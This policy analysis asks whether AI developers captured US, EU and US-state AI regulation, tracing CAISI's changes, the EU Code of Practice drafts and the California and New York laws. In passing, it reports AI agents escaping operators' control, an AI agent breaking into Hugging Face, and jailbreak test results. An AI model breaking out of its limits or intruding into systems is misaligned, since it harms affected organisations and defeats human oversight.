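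In 2023, Japan's Diet let reactors run for more than 60 years by not counting time spent shut down. The Nuclear Regulation Authority still inspects ageing reactors, but METI now decides how long they may operate. The authority's five commissioners, who usually act by consensus, approved their part of the plan by four votes to one.

Industry wanted these changes in both countries, but elected leaders made them openly, in the name of energy security. Carpenter and Moss think that makes capture less likely. Whether the changes hurt the public depends on how much the faster reviews reduce safety, and too few have been finished so far to measure that.

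## Has the US government's AI testing centre been captured?

The public record on CAISI fits political control better than industry capture. White House and security officials made most of the decisions that weakened the centre in 2026, while OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's power. Industry more plausibly influenced the government's decision to keep testing voluntary and ask developers to police themselves. But officials have withheld documents that could settle the question, so this conclusion is provisional.

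### From safety institute to industry's contact

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

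In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other groups, which advises on measuring AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments.

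Under its current mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for testing. It is supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The office that tests developers' models is therefore also supposed to help those developers resist strict foreign rules, a dual mandate much like those of Japan's nuclear regulator and the Minerals Management Service.

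A mission like this makes capture easier, but doesn't show that it happened. Developers need someone in government to talk to, and testers who depend on voluntary access can't do much without good relations with developers. By October 2026 the centre was also writing guidance on AI agents acting against their operators' wishes, so its focus on demonstrable risks hadn't led it to ignore that more speculative danger.

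The centre's best-known early report under its new name, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

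The tests supported only the narrower conclusion that DeepSeek's models were less capable and easier to misuse than the American models in the comparison. They didn't show that the American models were safe, since a model can outperform a weaker one and still be dangerous. Lutnick's presentation was perception management, and it helped American developers. But a commerce secretary in a trade contest with China would have wanted to say the same thing even if no developer had asked him to.

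### How the White House took control

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to ABC News. People worried about the revolving door might have welcomed Burns's removal, because he had come straight from a company whose models he would be testing.

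On 5 May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under these agreements, developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do when they don't refuse. By then CAISI had already evaluated some unreleased models. Later that month the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. White House officials had ordered its removal while they worked on an executive order, according to sources in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

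President Trump planned to sign a version of that order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI czar, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note to clients from the lobbying firm BGR. On 2 June Trump signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409.

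The order gave the main job to other agencies. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to create classified benchmarks of AI models' hacking ability. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it does not authorise a lic
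ence or preclearance requirement, as Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* points out. Congressman Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the House's AI caucus, objected that companies could go on releasing powerful models as before, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

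The benchmarks have two weaknesses even if everyone takes part. They measure only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent advice on biological weapons could stay below the threshold. The NSA's director also both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu warns that no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. She proposes using federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't take developers' money, as independent assessors.

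About a week after the signing, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order. The order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in testing. Other officials were upset because they thought the order created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

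The centre still released an assessment on 17 July, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), of a Chinese model that anyone can download. The testers judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and possibly harder to jailbreak than other Chinese ones, although its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. The favourable findings are some evidence against capture, because an office that wrote only what American industry wanted to hear would have had reason to leave them out.

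So ABC News' statement that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too strong. The public does lack test results for American models, but these were scarce even before June. NIST's recent updates list assessments of only two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both Chinese.

#### Blocking models without the testers

In mid-2026 the government also intervened directly in releases. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials.

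CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer reports that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome. The decision resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Sacks, Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

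These interventions are strong evidence against the simplest account of capture, in which the government does whatever AI developers want. They also show that the United States can delay a model's release without a licensing law, although it lacked a process in which test results determined whether to do so.

### A secret framework and a public pact

The agencies finished their voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta still hadn't seen the details on the morning of 4 August, when officials were due to brief them. People expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

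Companies that had captured the process would normally have seen a draft, so Semafor's report counts against the idea that they wrote the framework. They could still have influenced it. If the framework was mostly copied from existing evaluations, it would include terms that developers had already negotiated with CAISI.

By 10 September the administration still hadn't published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

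In late September, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump and the leaders of AI companies signed a separate pact. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing" and called the pact morally binding. The companies promised internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee those teams, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Experti varují před AI, Trump brzdit nechce* (2026).

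In October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force began by telling developers to report incidents and warning them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own standards body.

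On 16 October the testing centre, by now called CAISSI, and two security agencies published ten practices for handling AI agents that break out of the limits their operators set. Developers should limit what agents can reach, test the controls before relying on them, and have a way to shut agents down. They should also voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA, and tell the public "where appropriate", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The advice looks sensible, but each developer's own senior leaders decide whether the risk is low enough to go ahead. NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", roughly how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

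In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by ABC News feared that political appointees might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Either way, the informal arrangement is worrying because it leaves fewer records of who asked for what.

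Most recently, the task force met with six signatories on 3 December: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines they set. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of its board should also meet by 31 January to review compliance.

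These dates make the pact easier to check. As late as November, ABC News reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. But a company can meet every deadline without changing a release, because the deadlines cover who does the checking and don't specify what result would stop a model from being released.

### Who wanted what?

To apply the test for capture, we need a standard for what the government should have done. A reasonable one is that someone independent of the developer should test every frontier model for serious dangers before release, and later publish enough for outsiders to tell whether the developer dealt with any it found. This standard could be wrong, for instance if even a short, delayed summary helped attackers more than it helped the public.

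Government policy on publication has moved away from this standard. The record on testing is mixed. The centre kept working and the executive order brought in agencies with more expertise in cyberattacks, but participation remained voluntary. It is harder to tell whether industry caused any of this, and the answer differs from one decision to the next.

| Decision | What is known about industry's part | Explanation that fits best |
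|---|---|---|
| Removing Burns | No company is known to have asked for it | Political control |
| Halting public assessments | OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's power | Political control |
| Restricting Anthropic's models | The order hurt a leading developer, though business leaders had some influence | Political control |
| Scaling back the executive order | Sacks, a technology investor, reportedly objected to the draft | Ideology or capture |
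| Relying on self-policing | Leading developers signed the pact | Ideology or capture |
| Keeping the budget at $10 million | OpenAI asked for more money for the centre | Lack of capacity |

In the first three rows, policy followed orders from the White House even when that hurt a leading company or went against its advice. Policy also shifted as Cairncross, Bessent and Sacks gained or lost influence. We would expect both under political control.

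OpenAI's support for the centre is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The company already had a working relationship with CAISI, and AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal that developers might worry about security officials slowing their releases. If OpenAI expected CAISI to be the easier examiner, it had a selfish reason to defend it. OpenAI's position does suggest that the June halt wasn't a favour to the company, but we can infer little from it about how tough CAISI had been before then.

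The strongest case for industry influence involves Sacks. He and other White House advisers warned that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, could slow deployment and hinder innovation. He made his career investing in technology companies, and after leaving as AI czar he joined the president's technology advisory council. But the administration had favoured light regulation from the start, and the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Sacks may simply have believed what he said. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that companies prompted him, or that he acted to protect investments, before calling this capture.

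The September pact raises a similar problem. If developers talked the president out of a binding rule and offered to police themselves instead, the pact is a good example of weakening capture. If the alternative was no agreement, it is a modest improvement. Nobody has published the drafts or correspondence that would show which of these happened.

There are legitimate reasons for some of the secrecy. Details of how a model breaks into computer networks would help criminals, and developers could more easily train their models to pass published benchmarks. These reasons don't explain as well why the government withheld the whole framework, including how a company joins and what happens after a bad result. In August, five Democratic senators suggested a compromise when they asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They complained mostly that decisions were unpredictable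 and could push customers towards Chinese models. Officials captured by industry would have had little reason to create that problem for American developers.

The centre left some work undone because it lacked capacity. Its $10 million a year doesn't buy much testing of models that cost far more than that to build. But lack of capacity can't explain why the White House removed a director or told staff to stop publishing.

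Several kinds of evidence would make capture more likely than political control:

- emails or meeting notes in which a company asked officials to stop the reports, or to avoid testing for a particular danger
- a draft of the May order with strict terms that disappeared after a company objected, without any new evidence
- an unpublished CAISI finding of serious danger in an American model that officials publicly described as safe
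- a pattern of leniency towards companies whose leaders gave money to the president's party

The US government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI. OpenAI's president and his wife gave heavily to mostly Republican causes in the 2026 elections, while Anthropic funded a network that wanted stronger safeguards. But Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and the two companies' models may have differed enough in danger to justify the different treatment. The test results, which are secret, would help settle this.

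### What unpublished findings do to the risk

Secret testing can still make people safer. Suppose the centre's first 40 evaluations found 8 serious flaws (the 8 is invented). If the testers told the developers privately and the developers fixed all 8 before release, secrecy did not harm the models' users. If the developers fixed only 2, they released models with 6 serious flaws that the government knew about.

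The May announcement mentioned "voluntary product improvements" but gave no examples, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. A developer that fixed every flaw also gets no more public credit than one that fixed none.

Secrecy will reassure some people, who will assume that classified testing by the NSA must be thorough, but others will hear that the government has stopped publishing and suspect that it is hiding something, even if the latest models passed every test. If the White House was trying to manage perceptions, it doesn't seem to have done so very successfully, since the halt led to questions from Congress and a lot of bad press.

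Keeping test results secret does more harm later, when officials have to decide what to do about a dangerous model. An agency has less reason to hold a model back if nobody will ever find out that its testers warned against release. Publishing a summary some months after release, once the developer had fixed the flaws, would restore much of the pressure to act on such warnings without showing attackers how to exploit the model.

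### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it deals with many of the same developers and also depends on their cooperation. It has about eight times CAISI's budget according to ABC News, and almost six times its funding according to Transformer.

The two figures use different totals for CAISI's annual budget. ABC News counts only the $10 million that Congress provides each year. Transformer adds a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, for a total of $15 million a year. Eight times the first total is $80 million and six times the second is $90 million, so both ratios fit a British budget of somewhat over $80 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

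The British testers' findings are also easier to see. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. This may be partly because CAISI does some of its work in classified settings, where findings are harder to publish. But when a developer names a vulnerability and its fix, outsiders have some evidence that testing changed the model they are using.

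CAISI's low profile seems to have more to do with money and political support than with developers' influence. If their influence were the main cause, developers might have kept the British institute quiet too, but they haven't. The comparison is imperfect because American companies have much more influence, and more to lose, in Washington than in London.

The British institute isn't fully independent of industry either. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2025 it too dropped "safety" from its name, the same day the British government announced a partnership with Anthropic. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, has argued that testers who rely on voluntary access depend too much on the goodwill of the companies they examine. CAISI has the same weakness,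 and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, is also a former OpenAI researcher. Few people outside the leading companies know how to test their models well, so a rule against hiring former staff would make qualified testers hard to find.

Like CAISI, Britain's institute can't block a release, but it seems to have more influence within its own government. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These ties could also expose it to political control if a future prime minister found its results inconvenient.

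### Would a law protect the centre?

No law establishes CAISI. The executive branch created it and can rename, silence or move it. Several members of Congress from both parties want to change that.

The bill that has advanced furthest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. It would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient. He proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment because House rules limited how much the committee could authorise, according to Transformer's sources. Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately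 each year.

The bill would order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, State or War (formerly Defense), because Commerce's main mission is economic growth. A move might ease the conflict between promoting growth and testing for safety, but the State and War departments have foreign policy and military aims, and the Energy Department both promotes reactor development and approves certain test reactors.

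Obernolte has also worked on a broader draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorise $100 million a year, take the centre out of NIST, and let the centre license private organisations to audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. The bill would also override many state AI laws, and by July Democratic opposition to that provision had left the bill almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

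In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a September committee vote on another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, he wanted the bill to include rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

After its committee vote, the AI Security and Innovation Act still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

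A legal basis would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, and might help it keep good staff. But it wouldn't stop the White House from replacing a director after four days or ordering staff not to publish, unless the law gave the director a fixed term and required the centre to report its findings. Developers could still refuse testing, and a bigger budget would only let the centre test more of the models they choose to submit.

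## Did industry pressure weaken AI laws in Europe and the US states?

In Europe and several US states, companies asked for softer AI rules and got much of what they wanted, though some duties they opposed survived. Lawmakers publish successive drafts of bills and codes, so anyone can compare each version with the requests companies made before it. But a match between a request and the next draft is only weak evidence of capture, because hundreds of other people also comment on these drafts.

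### Europe's argument over general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act applied its strict duties to particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament proposed duties for all developers of general-purpose models, then called "foundation models". Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

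In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding duties on AI models. They wanted model makers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They argued that Europe had to stay competitive and that the law should govern uses of a technology instead of the technology itself. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany both lobbied against binding duties. Their governments hoped these young companies would compete with American ones.

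Negotiators reached a compromise in December. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it and respect copyright law. Only the makers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice.

A few weeks before the deal on the EU's AI Act, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) concluded that big technology companies had largely succeeded in keeping requirements off foundation models. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, was too pessimistic, since the final Act did impose binding duties. It later wrote that negotiators had severely watered down most of them. That is closer to the truth, because Parliament's version covered many more companies.

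Capture could explain the French and German position, but so could industrial policy. A government that wants a national champion may oppose rules on it even if no one lobbies it to. Cédric O's lobbying for Mistral shows that the company tried to influence the law, but we don't know what France would have done without that lobbying.

### What changed in the Code of Practice

The AI Office chose independent experts to write the Code, which went through four versions between November 2024 and July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that do can use it to show they comply with the Act. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

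Two of the companies' lobbying papers are public because Germany requires lobbyists to file them. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* criticises the code's second draft. Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* went to the German economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). The table compares some of the companies' requests with what the drafters did.

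| Request | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Make the assessment of large-scale illegal discrimination optional | Google and Microsoft | The third draft made it optional |
| Drop or loosen the numerical performance indicators | Google | The third draft dropped them |
| Require only "reasonable efforts" in copyright checks | Google | The third draft adopted this wording for some checks |
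| Drop an early report on models still in development | Microsoft | The final Code dropped it |
| Make outside assessment optional | Google and Microsoft | The final Code kept it compulsory, with exceptions |
| Take harmful manipulation off the compulsory list of risks | Microsoft | It stayed on the list |

These six requests don't give a success rate, because the papers contain many more.

The second draft separated the risks companies had to assess from those they should merely consider. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* found that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be made optional. The third draft made that change. After that, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, companies had to assess only four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological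 and nuclear weapons.

This change fares badly under Daniel Carpenter's benchmark of whether an agency followed the purpose of the law. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to the change.

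But the same definition requires a risk to be specific to the most capable models, and a small, old model can discriminate too. The drafters therefore had a legal reason for the change that didn't depend on Google or Microsoft. The final Code partly reversed the change. According to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), it removed the optional group, and companies must now analyse whether other risks are systemic. Torchio and Goodger still want a later revision to name discrimination.

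Under the third draft of the Code, a company would have had to send the AI Office an "adequacy assessment" four weeks after first notifying it of a powerful new model. The assessment would have covered the model's expected abilities, its dangers, and the company's plans for dealing with them. Microsoft objected that most companies would still be training the model at that point, so the assessment would be incomplete and misleading. In the final Code, full reports are due only when the model is released. Torchio and Goodger call this dangerous because regulators may discover a risk too late.

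A rough early forecast would help the AI Office decide which models to watch, and the company could correct it later, though Microsoft is right that it would often be wrong. This change looks more like capture than the one on discrimination because the public probably lost something, the final text matches the request, and the legal argument for the change is weaker. That doesn't prove capture, since the experts also wanted a simpler Code and nobody has published a record of why they dropped the assessment.

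**Outside assessment.** Google argued that compulsory third-party assessments could expose its intellectual property and create bottlenecks. Microsoft added that qualified assessors were scarce and that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing. A Verfassungsblog analysis (2025) gave Microsoft's legal argument some independent support by arguing that the third draft went beyond the Act. The drafters kept the requirement despite talk of removing it, according to Technology's Legal Edge. This is the best evidence that industry did not control the Code.

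The requirement exempts a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Microsoft had proposed something similar, encouraging outside assessment only for models that posed additional risks. Torchio and Goodger think companies will want to present each release as new, which would make the exemption hard to claim. But a developer could advertise a model as far more capable while telling the regulator that it was no more dangerous, so the exemption's effect depends a good deal on how strictly the AI Office interprets it.

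The final Code also lost its protections for whistleblowers, according to Torchio and Goodger. Neither Google nor Microsoft asked for this in its paper, so there is less reason to blame them for it. The Commission has since opened its own channel for whistleblowers.

#### Access and leverage

Companies that make models had dedicated workshops with the experts drafting the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 US companies among those invited, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance through an app and couldn't unmute themselves in meetings. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

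Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) say in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting process. Torchio and Goodger also criticise the loss of transparency in the last months, but think the Commission mostly ran the process skilfully.

The companies had leverage because signing was voluntary. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies refused to sign, so the drafters wanted to concede enough to get signatures. Meta's chief lobbyist had threatened not to sign. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government also pressured the Commission in a letter. If the Commission gave way because it feared US tariffs, political pressure explains the result at least as well as lobbying does, though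 companies may have asked Washington to send the letter.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the AI Code of Practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. When Google signed, it complained that the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

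### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone other parts of the AI Act through a "digital omnibus", a law that amends several earlier ones. It took effect on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* sets out the dates:

| Rule | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
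| AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

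The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, so companies would have had to prove they met requirements that hadn't been fully specified. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that member states were late in setting up the bodies that check compliance. It also cites the burden on smaller companies, for instance when it weakens the duty to make sure staff understand AI. Companies now have to "support" this understanding instead of ensuring a sufficient level of it.

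The lack of finished standards justifies some of the delay, but not all of it. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission had proposed applying the rules on high-risk uses six months after it confirmed that standards or guidance were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The final law uses only the latest date. If the standards were ready in January 2027, the rules would have applied that July under the Commission's version, five months earlier than under the final law. The fixed date does make it easier for companies and regulators to plan.

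Companies could influence the law through the standards, which industry employees help to write. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) objects to how much power large companies have in writing them. If companies had delayed the standards and then cited the delay as a reason to postpone the law, that would be strong evidence of capture. But heavy participation alone doesn't show that they did this, and technical standards are often late.

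Lawmakers also rejected some of the Commission's proposals. Companies that decide their own system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in a public database, and the limits on using sensitive personal data to check for bias stayed strict. The new ban on sexual images made the law tougher. The omnibus looks more like an ordinary tradeoff that industry welcomed than like capture, although the public lost 16 months of protection against problems such as faulty hiring systems.

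### The AI Office begins to enforce

The omnibus did not delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate the makers of these models, order changes and impose fines. Days earlier, an AI agent running on OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the safety group SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years".

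The office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set was about safety, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. In it, the office asked about outside evaluations, among other things, so it was already checking a duty that Google and Microsoft had tried to make optional. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

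If the answers to a request for information are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself. It may not have the staff to do so often. In 2025 Torchio and Goodger urged it to hire more technical experts and cited Britain's AI Security Institute, with 250 employees, as an example. Donald Trump has also threatened the EU over a fine on Google under a different law. If the AI Office never follows up on poor answers, investigators will have to work out whether the reason was lobbying, a lack of staff or fear of the US government.

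### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths.

Anthropic had already written to the legislature in July asking for amendments, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted several. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and largely limited fines to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then leaned towards supporting the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic weakened the bill, but it made its case in public, and Wiener may have needed the concessions to get any bill passed.

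California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He asked for better evidence and objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it would miss small models used in dangerous settings and might give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts to advise him. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047, yet the group recommended more openness about safety, as well as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

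In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires all three. It too selects developers by size, using computing power and revenue, which makes his earlier objection look like a pretext. A more charitable explanation is that SB 53 mostly requires documents, so covering the wrong company matters less than it would have under SB 1047.

Something similar happened in New York with a single bill, the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to make it more like California's SB 53.

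| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as agreed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those training models that cost over $100 million | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those that had spent over $100 million on training | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
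| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

Neither California's law nor New York's kept the proposed ban on releasing dangerous models, and both now consist mainly of what Casper and colleagues call process rules. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, New York's largest fine fell from 6% of that revenue to 0.6%, and the share is smaller for bigger companies. A draft of California's SB 53 also required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement shortly before the bill passed.

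Hochul's public reason was consistency with California, which has a real benefit because a company operating in both states can write one safety plan instead of two. This explanation fits the details fairly well, because New York's fines came down to about California's level. But it doesn't explain why New York kept its 72-hour deadline, when California's is usually much longer, or why it set up a new office to oversee developers. If Hochul had simply been doing the companies a favour, she would have had little reason to leave those in.

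Technology companies and investors lobbied against the original RAISE Act, and this probably had some effect. It is harder to say whether the public lost by it. Dropping the ban on models with "unreasonable" risks did serious harm if courts could have judged those risks sensibly, but it was an improvement if they would have blocked useful models at random. California and New York had no comparable law on frontier models before, so both ended up with more safety duties than they started with.

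When lawmakers want consistent rules, a weaker text can spread even to places where nobody lobbied for it. A draft federal bill from June 2026 used SB 53's revenue threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its definition of a catastrophe was also similar: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But the bill would have restored outside audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

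#### Colorado and Connecticut

Colorado retreated more clearly. Its 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mostly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the replacement, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

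The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it.

### Attempts to override the states

Many technology companies would prefer one federal law that overrides, or pre-empts, state laws on AI. Congress has so far refused to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt to attach pre-emption to unrelated legislation also failed.

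President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. By May 2026, several follow-up steps had stalled, including the Commerce Department's list of offending laws, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

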